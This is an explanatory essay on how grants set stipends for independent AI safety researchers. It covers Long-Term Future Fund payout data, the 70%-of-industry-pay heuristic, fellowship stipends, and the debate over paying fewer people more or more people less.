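# How much grants should pay independent AI safety researchers

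## Who funds independent AI safety researchers and what the grants pay

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways nobody intended. Most people who do this work full time are employed by a university, a nonprofit or a lab (a company that develops leading AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind). Independent researchers have no employer and choose their own projects. They live on grants, and the part of a grant that pays for their time and living costs is the stipend. Much of the money, and most of the debate over how large stipends should be, comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Some funders and grantees think a stipend should approach what the researcher could earn in industry, and others think it should stay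 modest so that the same budget supports more people.

Grants go to both established researchers and newcomers. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a year's stipend for John Wentworth, an established theorist, and $60,000 for a philosopher to spend a year moving into alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Many other grantees come out of MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Grantees' work can closely resemble research at AI labs. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe how Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham, both living on grants, used sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding human-readable features inside a language model, at about the time Anthropic published similar research. Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers doing this work.

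All of those grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-funded grantmaker that began in 2017 and made many small grants to individuals, mostly for work on AI risk. EA Funds, which ran it, counts more than 820 grants over the fund's life, worth just under $35 million in total. Anyone could apply at any time. A fund manager, usually someone who worked in the field and made grants part-time, evaluated the application, adjusted the budget and recommended an amount. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the recommendation. If managers disagreed they could vote, and the fund tended to approve a grant when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral. Most large funders would not consider requests below the hundreds of thousands of dollars. The LTFF pointed out in late 2024 that this made it the obvious place for many individuals to apply, and sometimes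 the only one.

Manifund does the same job on a public website, where applicants post their projects and budgets and donors discuss and fund them. Some of the money passes through regrantors, people to whom a donor has given a budget to award at their own discretion. Applicants can't explain private circumstances in confidence, and nobody guarantees that anyone with money to give will look at a given project. The site is still active, and its regrantors' largest awards include $100,000 of bridge funding for Lyptus Research in April 2026. Awards of that size tend to go to organisations or whole projects, so it is hard to infer a stipend from them.

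### How a grant differs from a job

A $100,000 stipend is worth less than a $100,000 salary. Caleb Parikh, then head of EA Funds, wrote in an appendix to the report by Bergal and colleagues that the LTFF provided no health insurance, office space or operations support, and that its stipends often gave less financial security than full-time employment. The fund still expected grantees to work full-time, about as intensely as in an ordinary job in the field. In exchange, grantees got more flexibility than most organisations allow.

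Grantees may also have to work out and set aside their own tax, which an employer usually deducts before paying them. Oliver Habryka, an LTFF fund manager, listed payroll taxes, health insurance and administration as costs that employers often take care of but self-employed people must cover themselves. According to the MATS fellowship's *Frequently asked questions*, participants should also treat their money as a private grant and may owe tax on it under the rules of the country where they are tax residents.

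Grants commonly last between three and twelve months. The LTFF supported Logan Smith for two years, but in six-month instalments. A researcher who wants to continue has to apply again and wait for an answer, which took a median of 29 days in the period to April 2023. Approved grants were not always paid promptly. In mid-2023 the fund was short of cash and put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had met its bar for funding.

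The Long-Term Future Fund conceded that "the experience of being a grantee can often be quite poor", and hoped that programmes with mentors would serve trainees better. After evaluating Joseph Bloom's request for six months of funding, Thomas Larsen recommended the grant but also encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs at safety organisations, because he thought people generally get more done there than alone.

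### What the grants have paid

The LTFF's payout reports are the most detailed public record of stipends. Bergal and colleagues cover January 2022 to April 2023, when the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants. Zhang and colleagues cover the next eleven months, when it paid out $5.36 million in 141 grants. Both reports list stipends alongside tuition fees, laptops, conferences and seed money for organisations. The list below shows some of the grants for one person's research, converted to yearly rates.

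| Researcher | Decision | Grant | Period | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Turner | April 2023 | $220,000 | 12 months | $220,000 |
| John Wentworth | January 2024 | $200,000 | 12 months | $200,000 |
| Thomas Kwa | December 2023 | $75,000 | 6 months | $150,000 |
| Nicholas Kees Dupuis | March 2023 | $120,000 | 12 months | $120,000 |
| Joseph Bloom | February 2023 | $50,000 | 6 months | $100,000 |
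| Logan Smith | October 2023 | $40,000 | 6 months | $80,000 |
| Tamsin Leake | February 2023 | $30,000 | 6 months | $60,000 |
| Vanessa Kosoy | April 2023 | $100,000 | 24 months | $50,000 |
| Iván Godoy | April 2023 | $6,000 | 6 months | $12,000 |

Turner's rate is eighteen times Godoy's, though both grants were for full-time work. Location and experience explain part of the gap. Godoy was learning the field and planned to start a research group in Buenos Aires, while Turner had held several earlier LTFF grants. The fund had approved Turner's grant but not yet paid it when the report came out. Kosoy's grant covered only half her stipend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, paid the other half, so her total was closer to $100,000 a year.

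Dividing a listed grant by its length sometimes gives the wrong figure for a researcher's pay, because some grants cover expenses, part-time work or more than one person. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $121,575 for a year, of which $71,000 was stipend and the rest went on contractors and other expenses. Ross Nordby's $40,000 paid for a year of part-time research. The Long-Term Future Fund later published fictionalized versions of some borderline grants. One paid three people a total of $65,000 for three months' work on a benchmark, or about $87,000 a year each. Another paid $60,000 for six months of independent research, or $120,000 a year.

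The LTFF said in late 2024 that its typical stipend was about $100,000 a year. Its individual stipends from 2025 and 2026 are much harder to document, so fellowships provide better evidence of current rates.

### Fellowships that compete for the same people

Several programmes now offer prospective grantees a stipend, a desk, a mentor and computing power. The stipends for 2026 and early 2027 vary considerably.

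| Programme | Stipend | Yearly rate | Provided on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship, winter 2027 | $1,600 a week | $83,200 | Housing, meals, travel, office, compute |
| MATS extension | $7,680 a month | $92,160 | Housing, compute |
| Astra Fellowship | $8,400 a month | $100,800 | Workspace, about $15,000 a month of compute for empirical work |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 cohorts | $3,850 a week | $200,200 | Benefits, about $15,000 a month of compute |
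| MATS Residency | $155,000 to $285,000 a year | the same | Health insurance, retirement plan, compute |

The yearly rates are useful for comparison, but the shorter programmes pay for only part of a year. The main MATS fellowship lasts twelve weeks and pays $19,200. MATS has just raised its monthly rate, from $5,000 for autumn 2026 to an advertised $6,400 for the winter cohort. More than 80% of the fellows who apply for an extension of six to twelve months get one. MATS also provides free housing in Berkeley or London, which makes the package worth considerably more than the cash. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship.

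Anthropic pays its fellows roughly $67,000 over four months, a rate more than twice that of MATS and about double the LTFF's typical rate. The fellows are not independent in the way LTFF grantees were, because Anthropic's mentors pitch the projects and the research has to fit the company's priorities. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined its staff full-time.

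The MATS Residency comes much closer to a well-paid version of the independent grant. Residents pursue their own agenda for 6 to 24 months, and according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, advisors are available as a resource but do not supervise them. Residents also get paid leave, insurance and up to $25,000 for relocation. The bottom of the pay range is higher than all but two of the yearly rates in the LTFF table. But there are at most 30 places a year, and MATS wants experienced researchers with a substantial body of work, which rules out many of the newcomers the LTFF used to support. Applications for the first intake closed on October 31, 2026, with final offers due in late December.

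### Plenty, shortage and the expected return of money

Money was plentiful in early 2022, when the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX were giving to EA causes on a large scale. FTX collapsed that November. At the end of the year, the LTFF raised its bar for funding to a level that 28% of its earlier 2022 grants would not have met. Applications grew from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. By July 2023 the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending. The bar peaked around September. Excluding applications the fund rejected without full evaluation, the acceptance rate fell from 50% in the first payout report to 23.7% in the second.

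In 2023, Habryka thought it plausible that the fund should cut stipends substantially, and accept losing some talent, to cope better with shocks of this kind, but he was very uncertain. It seems that no general cut followed. The average LTFF grant was about $37,000 in the first report and $38,000 in the second, while the number of grants fell from about 20 a month to 13. Wentworth's yearly stipend rose from $180,000 to $200,000, Smith's rate stayed the same, and David Udell's funding went from $100,000 for a year to $80,000 including computing costs. The fund seems to have dealt with the shortage mostly by turning more people away, though averages over such varied grants are crude evidence.

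The funding squeeze then eased. Open Philanthropy, a large EA-aligned funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, matched donations to the LTFF two to one. By the time Zhang and colleagues reported on the year to March 2024, the bar for grants was back to about its early-2023 level. The Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated $34.33 million to organisations in 2025, about $29 million of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). That is nearly as much as the LTFF gave away in its whole existence.

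In August 2026, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced that they would close it. *Closing the LTFF* says that they had other work they thought more valuable and that several new grantmakers had entered the field. It does not list lack of money as a reason. Grants to individuals were also among those that created legal complications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which now houses EA Funds. The old managers will direct up to three-quarters of the remaining balance, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that Habryka started. The platform expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million from several donors in its first round and to hold further rounds about every three months. Individuals are eligible, and the platform has taken over most pending LTFF applications.

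The rest of the balance helps to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, in the expectation that much more money will follow. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending across all causes. A good part of that would come from Anthropic's founders and staff. The company filed to go public on October 26, 2026, and its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, as Fortune (October 2026) reported in "Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...". As of early December, this giving is still largely a forecast, and the new fund opened with only about $1 million.

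It is also unclear how much of the money would reach people who work alone. EA Funds argues that the field already has plenty of ways to find and train individuals but lacks organisations able to hire them. The Transformative AI Fund accepts applications from individuals, with grants typically below $150,000, but its launch announcement contains no formula for stipends. The closest thing to a published standard is still the LTFF's rule that a stipend should be about 70% of what the grantee would earn in industry.

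## How funders calculate a stipend

Caleb Parikh set out the 70% rule in an appendix to the LTFF's April 2023 payout report. After deciding to support an applicant, a fund manager estimated what that person could earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they planned to do the research. The manager then compared the applicant's request with 70% of that figure. If the two were close, the fund paid the requested amount. If they were far apart, the manager considered raising or lowering the amount based on factors such as the applicant's track record.

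Parikh added that managers were more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one. If two applicants could each earn $150,000 in industry, the benchmark for both is $105,000. The one who asks for $140,000 will probably get less, while the one who asks for $70,000 may well get exactly that. In practice, the rule works more like a loose upper limit than a pay scale, and applicants who ask for little can lose a lot of money. Parikh did not say how far a request had to be from the benchmark before a manager would change it.

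Parikh's reasons were that the fund wanted to pay people fairly and let them move into the work "without making huge sacrifices", while saving money and discouraging opportunists. These reasons support paying somewhat less than industry, but they do not explain why the figure should be 70% rather than 60% or 80%. Parikh called it a heuristic and said that managers used it especially for new, unproven grantees.

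Managers also adjusted the 70% figure for individual applicants. One guest fund manager said the LTFF probably wouldn't pay 70% to someone who could earn $300,000 in industry, but might pay the full amount or more to someone who could earn only $50,000. The percentage therefore tended to fall as industry pay rose, which made stipends more equal than a flat 70% would have. The same manager considered how good the research was and whether the applicant needed the money, for instance because they had a family or lived in an expensive city.

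No funder now has a published commitment to the 70% rule, so an applicant can cite it as a precedent but can't count on anyone following it. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund are still distributing about $2.8 million as they close it, and they may well keep their old habits. Much of that money will pass through Lightcone Commons, where evaluators rank projects, funders decide how much weight to give each evaluator, and funders who want the same project split its cost. That procedure doesn't determine what one person should earn, so the applicant's own budget may matter more than it did before. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on its new Transformative AI Fund that break down grants by size, which could eventually show what the fund pays individuals.

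### A worked example

Suppose a machine-learning engineer with a few years' experience wants to do independent research and could live in San Francisco, London or Warsaw. The salaries and costs below are illustrative assumptions, in US dollars before income tax.

| | San Francisco | London | Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry salary | $220,000 | $130,000 | $70,000 |
| Stipend at 70% | $154,000 | $91,000 | $49,000 |
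| Costs an employer would bear | $30,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| What remains | $124,000 | $81,000 | $44,000 |
| Share of industry salary | 56% | 62% | 63% |

The San Francisco costs are $11,000 in extra payroll tax, $9,000 for health and disability insurance, and $10,000 for a desk and equipment. They turn a 30% pay cut into a 44% cut. The gap is smaller in London and Warsaw, mainly because public healthcare covers most of what an American has to insure privately.

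Such costs are easy to leave out of a budget. *Things for grant applicants to remember about living* notes that self-employed people often pay both the employer's and the employee's share of payroll taxes, sometimes every quarter, and that young Americans come off their parents' health insurance at 26. The guide also recommends short-term disability insurance, which replaces income for roughly one to six months of illness or recovery from childbirth. Most of these policies cover pregnancy only if they began before it, and many exclude it for the policy's first 9 or 12 months, so a researcher who wants this cover has to buy a policy well in advance.

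Parikh's procedure has no step for adding the cost of missing benefits, so applicants who want that money have to include it in their request. A request that includes $30,000 of these costs will look high next to the benchmark unless the applicant lists them separately.

Some people start from their household expenses instead. In *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, a collection of Facebook comments reposted to the forum LessWrong, one researcher described applying for a first grant in 2020 with a mortgage and daycare to pay for. The researcher used a large spreadsheet to arrive at a figure of $150,000 a year. This was much less than the researcher's industry pay, but asking for it still felt embarrassing because other applicants seemed to be asking for a third to a fifth as much. People in the field said that the request was fine and that funders would probably care more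 about the project than the price, and a funder did agree to pay it. Budgeting from need ensures that the researcher can afford to do the work, which a percentage of industry pay can't guarantee. But it also makes a parent cost the funder more than a childless colleague who does the same research.

### Choosing the comparison job

The result of the 70% rule depends almost entirely on which job the fund manager uses for comparison. Parikh wrote that some grantees could earn over $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI labs. Seventy percent of $400,000 is $280,000, well above the $220,000 that the LTFF approved for Alexander Turner, the highest rate among the grants listed earlier. The fund's typical stipend of about $100,000 is 70% of a salary of about $143,000. Either most grantees could have earned much less than Parikh's best-paid examples, or managers were not using lab salaries as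 the benchmark, and probably both were true.

| Comparison job | Yearly pay | 70% of that pay |
|---|---|---|
| Lab researcher, upper end, 2023 | $400,000 | $280,000 |
| Anthropic Fellow, 2026 | $200,200 | $140,140 |
| AI safety or EA nonprofit, most common disclosed pay, 2023 | $178,000 | $124,600 |
| Assistant professor, one example | $150,000 | $105,000 |
| PhD student, one example | $40,000 | $28,000 |

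The lab figure is more than three years old, and only some grantees could have earned it. The rate for Anthropic's fellows is more recent and probably closer to what a promising newcomer could get.

The nonprofit figure comes from Ryan Kidd of MATS, who gathered pay data for AI safety and EA organisations from 2019 to 2023 when MATS was reviewing its own salaries. He used tax filings, in which American nonprofits must disclose what they pay their directors, officers and best-paid staff. Many employees who earned under $100,000 are missing. Kidd thought this made little difference to the yearly medians, but the data still represent senior people better than someone on a first research grant. He also found that organisations of similar size paid quite different amounts for equivalent roles, so a fund manager who wanted to match nonprofit pay would have to choose which nonprofit to use.

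Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that Oliver Habryka runs, had its own version of the 70% rule. In 2021 it offered industry pay minus 30%, starting at about $150,000. Readers of the announcement disagreed about what this meant, because industry pay could be an average local programmer's salary, 70% of which would be fairly low for the people Lightcone hoped to hire, or the best offer they could get, 70% of which would be generous by nonprofit standards. Habryka said he meant roughly the second, except in extreme cases such as someone who might otherwise found a billion-dollar company. For senior candidates, he expected to ask a third party for an estimate or to negotiate using evidence from the candidate. A grantmaker with hundreds of small applications can hardly do this for each one, so LTFF managers had to guess.

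Stipends based on academic salaries would be lower. After the LTFF published its rule, a commenter asked why the fund didn't match those salaries, since so many grantees were doing academic research. One reply was that professors get much of their reward in prestige, tenure and power over graduate students, while the LTFF could offer none of these and had to pay in money, as companies do. The commenter had pointed to the University of California's salary scale, but others doubted that it was representative, because it covers all ten campuses, many of them in cheaper places than Berkeley, and leaves out consulting income. The first Berkeley computer science professor one person looked up earned over $300,000, and another person found an assistant professor earning $150,000. Someone from the fund thought that most grantees were between graduate students and early-career professors, which would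 make famous professors a poor comparison.

The point about non-monetary rewards also counts against paying independent researchers like PhD students. One alignment project offered research assistants about $35,000 a year and defended this as normal for academia, where people also receive mentorship and training. A PhD student on about $40,000 replied that low pay was worth accepting for a degree that employers recognise worldwide, which the project couldn't offer. A grant to work alone doesn't lead to a degree either, and it usually comes without a supervisor. A funder that uses academic pay as its benchmark should at least add something for what is missing.

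### What fund managers disagreed about

Managers who agreed on a comparison job could still disagree about what a stipend was for. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Zhang (2023) named unusually high stipend requests as one of the things they argued about. They disagreed partly about particular grants and partly about which principle should determine pay in general. The principles Zhang listed were expected value, fairness among grantees, equal sacrifice by funder and grantee, a wish not to worsen power dynamics, and respect for the norms of other fields.

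On an expected-value view, a high stipend is fine if the research is worth more than anything else the money could fund. One LTFF manager described a rough test, which compares the cost of a proposed grant with that of a grant only just worth making. If the barely worthwhile grant costs $50,000, the work of a researcher who asks for $150,000 has to be worth more than three such grants. This helps the fund decide whether to pay $150,000 if it must, but it doesn't show that $150,000 is the right amount. If the researcher would do the same work for $110,000, paying $110,000 has the higher expected value, at least until the lower pay starts to affect the work or the researcher leaves.

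Two people who do equally good research may get very different stipends because one used to work at a technology company or is better at negotiating. A common pay scale would fix this, but the person with the better outside offer would give up much more. If the aim is equal sacrifice, a fixed percentage cut seems fairer, since everyone gives up the same share of their pay. Still, losing 30% of $50,000 hurts more than losing 30% of $400,000, which may be why the guest manager mentioned earlier was willing to match the lower salary in full but not the higher one.

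Defenders of Lightcone's policy used an analogy to argue that workers should accept less pay. Suppose you and your neighbour both want a hedge between your gardens, and your neighbour is a landscaper who charges $100 an hour. Your neighbour will enjoy the hedge too, so it seems fair for you to pay less than the full rate. A critic answered that if many other people benefit from the hedge, they should all contribute and hire somebody at the market rate, and the landscaper can donate like everyone else if they want to. The critic's version seems closer to AI safety, where nearly everyone would benefit and the researcher's own share is tiny. But the researcher may care about the work far more than most people do, and the analogy doesn't show how much that should lower their pay.

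Zhang used graduate students as an example of how these principles can conflict, but did not offer a solution. Seventy percent of what a computer science student could earn in industry is far more than universities pay, so the fund would break with academic norms and attract attention if it offered that much. But many of the students it funded had little interest in becoming professors and had gone to graduate school mainly because it was one of the few places to find good technical mentors. The prestige that is supposed to make up for low pay was worth less to them than to other students. If the fund stuck to academic rates, they would also earn less than its other grantees, even when their research was more valuable.

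Under another grantmaker's rule of thumb, a funder who would happily pay someone $90,000 to do the work independently should be willing to add $50,000 to the $40,000 their university already pays them, provided that they have a good plan for the money. This would at least deal with the unfairness between grantees, but the student would receive more than twice as much as their fellow students, so the fund would still be breaking with academic norms.

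### Expensive cities and cheap ones

The 70% rule uses industry pay where the grantee will work, so stipends are automatically lower in cheaper places. In the worked example, one researcher in San Francisco costs the funder slightly more than three in Warsaw. The question is whether funders should also deliberately look for researchers in places like Warsaw.

*Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* led to an argument on LessWrong about pay for independent alignment researchers. Thomas Larsen of the LTFF had proposed raising it to about $150,000 a year, depending on location, so that researchers could spend money to save time. One reader thought even this was too low to attract proven researchers, including in the much cheaper Dallas area. Another replied that $150,000 would pay for three top professors from Eastern European universities to work full-time, "and be happy about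 it".

The first reader supported hubs in cheaper places but argued that "offers need to compete with other offers, not just the cost of living." Some of those professors might accept low pay because they had families nearby or believed in the cause, the reader said, but a funder shouldn't rely on people taking much less than they could get elsewhere. The other side replied that people in Eastern Europe usually don't have well-paid alternatives, because employers there can find others who will work for less.

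Both could be right about different people. A professor who won't move and has no foreign offers may find $50,000 very attractive. A machine-learning engineer in the same city who can work remotely for an American company could earn far more than the local average. The typical local salary is only a first guess, so a fund manager needs to know what the applicant could earn, including from abroad.

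Funders can also benefit from researchers who would accept lower stipends only if those researchers apply. A participant in the same discussion was confident that a top professor who wanted $50,000 a year for AI safety would get it immediately, and said that such people weren't asking. In the LTFF's question session that Zhang organised, a fund manager hoped for more applications from outside the English-speaking world and Western Europe, partly because lower living costs would let the fund support more projects. The fund had received few relevant applications from these places. Researchers who need supervision also cost more than their stipends, wherever they live, because somebody has to supervise them.

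Funders can also reduce researchers' living costs by paying for housing directly, as MATS does in Berkeley and London. CEEALAR, a hostel in Blackpool, England, for people working on EA projects, offered housing, workspace and some basic services for about $1,400 a month. That is about $16,800 a year, less than any of the stipends in the worked example, but a hostel is unlikely to suit someone with a mortgage and children in daycare. Marcus Abramovitch, a regrantor on Manifund, wrote that he would broadly prefer to support CEEALAR over independent researchers.

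### Private decisions and public arguments

Outsiders could rarely see how the LTFF arrived at a stipend. Its payout reports gave the final amount, but usually not the applicant's original request or the salary the manager used for comparison. Habryka said in September 2023 that disagreements had little chance to surface even inside the fund, because most grants had a single evaluator. Since EA Funds joined the Centre for Effective Altruism, its managers' recommendations have also gone through an internal review there, according to the merger announcement. The review may make decisions more consistent, but it doesn't make them easier for applicants to predict.

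Manifund lets the public debate an applicant's proposed salary before anyone funds it, and it publishes each regrantor's reasons for a grant. Its regrantors typically give early projects $5,000 to $50,000 (Manifund, 2025). At $100,000 a year, that pays one person for between two and a half weeks and six months, so an applicant who wants a full year usually has to convince several donors that the rate is reasonable.

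One dispute in 2025 concerned communication, but the arguments also apply to research. In *Grow an AI Safety TikTok Channel*, Michaël Trazzi asked for money to post short video clips about AI risk. He offered to work in proportion to what he received, for example five weeks for $10,000, or about $104,000 a year. When donors had given $12,400, Abramovitch asked whether posting one to three clips a day was really full-time work that deserved a six-figure salary, and whether Trazzi would stop after "6 weeks and a day".

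Trazzi appears to have defended the rate by comparing it with a machine-learning engineer's salary in France and arguing that the work took skill and that newcomers would need time to get good at it. Abramovitch accepted only the point about time. He thought people often exaggerate what they could earn, and that nonprofit work shouldn't pay someone's maximum earning potential. He was fairly confident that students, or EAs in poorer countries, could achieve four or five times as much for the same money. He apologised for singling Trazzi out, since he had the same complaint about many AI safety projects, and did not ask for the donations to be returned.

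Abramovitch had been easier to persuade about Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. He noticed that it was expensive per person compared with other projects on Manifund. He gave $9,999 after its head, Marius Hobbhahn, explained that Apollo had to compete with the big labs for staff and that its people were already taking a significant pay cut.

Abramovitch was also happy to pay an independent researcher almost exactly the rate Trazzi had requested. In 2023 he gave Joseph Bloom $25,000 and wrote that $50,000 for six months would be ideal, which matches the $100,000 a year Bloom had received from the LTFF. Bloom had strong endorsements, and according to one endorser many people wanted to hire him, but Abramovitch thought almost any interested EA could make Trazzi's video clips. He was judging both requests partly by what it would cost to get the same work from someone else.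 The 70% rule leaves that out because it is based only on what the applicant could earn.

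## The case for higher pay and the case for funding more people

A fund with $1 million a year for stipends can support ten researchers at $100,000 or five at $200,000. Doubling the stipend halves the number of researchers, so it is worth doing only if the average funded year becomes more than twice as valuable. Raising the stipend from $100,000 to $120,000 reduces the number to a little over eight, so the average year has to become at least 20% more valuable.

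A fund that supports fewer people can raise the average output per researcher simply by dropping its weakest applicants. Suppose ten researchers together produce 100 units of value. If they are all equally good, dropping five loses half the value. But if they produce 40, 20, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2 units, the best five account for 84 of the 100. Funding only those five at double the pay costs the same as funding all ten, and produces more value if the higher pay raises their output by more than 19%.

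| Where the value comes from | Ten people at $100,000 | Best five at $200,000 | Extra output needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 100 | 50 | 100% |
| Mostly a few people | 100 | 84 | 19% |

Raising one person's pay can be much more cost-effective than raising everyone's. If a researcher who produces 40 units of work would leave at $100,000 but stay at $200,000, the fund can cover the raise by dropping someone who produces 2.

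All of this assumes that the fund knows who its best researchers are before they do the work. If it picks five of the ten at random, it should expect to lose half the value, however unequal the ten are. A fund that expects a few people to matter enormously, but can't tell which ones, has good reason to pay less and fund more people. So two fund managers can agree that research talent is very unequal and still disagree about stipends. The case for high pay is stronger for someone like John Wentworth, who has years of published work to judge, than for a promising newcomer.

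The trade-off also changes if a fund runs out of good applicants before it runs out of money. If only six people meet the bar, the fund can pay each of them $166,000 without turning anyone away, or it can pay them less and save the rest or spend it on something else. Higher pay might also attract more good applicants, but each one can cost the fund far more than their own stipend. If raising the rate from $100,000 to $150,000 increases the number of good researchers from ten to twelve, the total bill rises from $1 million to $1.8 million. The two extra people then cost $400,000 each, because the other ten would have worked for $100,000 anyway. The fund can avoid much of this cost by negotiating with each applicant, but it would then pay people differently for similar work.

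Whether AI safety is short of people depends on their seniority. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that many talented juniors were trying to enter the field but organisations lacked senior researchers to supervise them, even where they had funding. The interviewees were mostly talking about jobs, so this is indirect evidence about grants. Still, a newcomer who works alone presumably needs guidance at least as much as one with an employer.

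### Who would apply if stipends were higher

In *Considerations on Compensation*, a software engineer who gave money to AI safety responded to Lightcone's 2021 pay announcement by arguing for market salaries. The engineer had in mind an employer with plenty of money, and so discussed the benefits of higher pay but not what else the money could buy.

The most obvious recruits are people who already agree with the mission but work in industry and donate. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a typical nonprofit salary makes it hard to have children or own a house within commuting distance of the office. People who already have both can't easily cut their spending. Others want savings in case their circumstances change, especially if they aren't sure that advanced AI will arrive soon.

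The engineer also thought that a few years at a small nonprofit could harm a programmer's later career, and that this might cost more than the pay cut. For example, someone who gives up $50,000 a year for two years loses $100,000. If they then return to industry and earn $20,000 a year less than they otherwise would have for ten years, they lose another $200,000. The engineer made an exception for organisations that do large-scale machine learning, which look good on a CV. A year of independent research could help or harm a researcher's career, depending on whether they have work to show for it.

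The engineer conceded that money probably won't win over people who know about AI safety and aren't convinced by it, but hoped that news of a nonprofit with big-tech salaries would spread on programming forums and reach people who had never heard of EA. This seems less likely to work for grants, because applicants have to propose a worthwhile project before they get funding, whereas someone applying for a job can learn about the field after being hired.

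Low pay may drive away experienced people without causing a visible shortage of applicants. A former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell once guessed that cutting Open Philanthropy's starting salary by $10,000 to $15,000 would reduce its applicants from 800 to 500 or 600. That would still be plenty, but those who dropped out might be the most experienced, since they tend to have better offers and are more likely to have mortgages, debts or dependants.

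Experienced people also face barriers other than pay. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals, with 15 years' experience on average, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career move they had made. A larger stipend helps such people only if they get a grant.

Higher pay can also save working time, as Thomas Larsen argued. Childcare, meal deliveries or a flat near an office can free up hours for research. A raise pays for itself in this way only if it increases output by at least the same percentage as the stipend. For someone who works 40 hours a week on a $100,000 stipend, an extra $5,000 has to produce about two more hours of good research a week. A parent could probably gain that much time by spending the money on childcare, although tax would take some of it. An extra $50,000 has to produce 20 more hours, and hardly anyone can buy that much time. Productivity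 is therefore a good argument for modest raises but a poor one for matching industry pay.

### Twice as many people at half the pay

dy, a user of the EA Forum, disliked the practice of funding researchers in the world's most expensive places and setting their pay at what Google would offer, minus a discount. For the same money, an organisation could hire twice as many people at half the salary. dy thought that many of the best people would still accept, because they care more about whether their surroundings help them work and whether the institution is prestigious. Twice as many supportive colleagues might even attract them more than the lower salary put them off.

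dy wanted pay to depend on need, and wanted organisations to let people work from India, the former Soviet countries or Europe. Some researchers from these places move to the Bay Area for a job when they would rather have stayed at home. dy made an exception for people who already have high salaries, since they would be angry about a cut.

A commenter replied that salaries roughly track skill, and that getting the most competent people mattered far more than avoiding bad optics. This is a good answer to people who just find high salaries distasteful, but it doesn't really answer dy, who thought that equally competent people would come for less. If dy is right, the same budget buys twice as much competence at the lower salary. The disagreement depends on how many good candidates would turn down the lower offer, and neither of them had data on that.

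dy also believed that big advances in mathematics had tended to come from unexpected people with unusual insights, rather than from large, focused research programmes. If alignment works like that, a funder can't easily pick the winners and should back many people. But much of the field's work consists of experiments on existing research agendas, where it is easier to see who is good.

The shortage of supervisors is a more serious problem for the plan. If the extra people are juniors, they will need mentors, and MATS Research's interviewees thought each senior researcher could mentor only a few before quality suffered. AI tools may make this worse. Interviewees found that senior engineers got much more out of these tools, because juniors often accepted badly designed code without question. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. The plan looks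 better if the extra people are experienced researchers in cheaper countries, which is partly what dy had in mind.

Some people will work for very little in return for non-monetary rewards. Jobs at well-known EA organisations offer status, a sense of purpose and membership of a group that many applicants admire. One EA project advertised a full-time job that paid nothing except a place to live at the Blackpool hostel now called CEEALAR. Ten people applied, though that doesn't show that any of them was the best person for the job. Prestige and belonging may appeal most to people at the start of their careers, while a parent might prefer paid leave or more money.

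A grant to work alone offers less of all this than a job does. In *As an independent researcher, what are the biggest*, one researcher agreed that the lack of longer-term funding was a problem but thought that working alone was the biggest one. They also missed having an institution to promote their work and help with things like proofreading and graphic design. Funding twice as many people to work alone doesn't by itself give them the supportive colleagues in dy's argument.

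A funder who wants that benefit also has to pay for a shared office. If a desk and equipment cost $10,000 a year, as in the San Francisco example, $1 million supports 16 people at $50,000 each instead of 20. That is still more than the ten it would support at $100,000 each with no office, so the extra cost doesn't defeat the case for funding more people. Some grantees may also gain more from a desk near other researchers than from another $10,000 in their stipend.

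### When good pay takes people from other nonprofits

An organisation that raises pay to recruit from industry may end up recruiting from other nonprofits. In *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers*, a Princeton economist worried that people stay at well-paid organisations such as GiveWell even when they could do more good elsewhere. The economist knew of two recent cases in which a nonprofit's favourite candidate liked the job but already earned considerably more, one at GiveWell and the other at the Gates Foundation. Neither nonprofit felt able to match the salary, because the new hire would have earned more than their supervisor and the nonprofit would have had to raise many other people's pay too.

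One commenter thought the bigger loss was talented people who never enter the sector because of the pay cut. The economist agreed that higher pay across the sector would be good, but didn't know whether the best-paying organisations were drawing people from companies or from each other. One could check by asking staff where they came from and what other jobs they considered. A GiveWell employee explained that GiveWell compares salaries at similar organisations when setting pay, but doesn't consider the effect on other employers. Coefficient Giving has begun to offer modest severance to people who leave voluntarily, so that high pay is less likely to keep them in jobs they would otherwise leave.

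Another commenter pointed out that well-paid staff can donate more. The economist replied that an employer can also pay less and donate the difference itself. Similarly, a fund that expects grantees to donate part of their stipends could use that money for another grant.

Independent researchers have no supervisor whose salary must stay above theirs, so a funder can raise one stipend without raising a whole organisation's pay. But a generous stipend could tempt someone to leave a small safety nonprofit and work alone, which would be a loss if Larsen was right that people generally get more done in organisations. EA Funds raised a similar concern about its own grants in 2023. It warned donors that small grants support a community of grant-seekers, some of whom might do more good in technology, policy or academic jobs.

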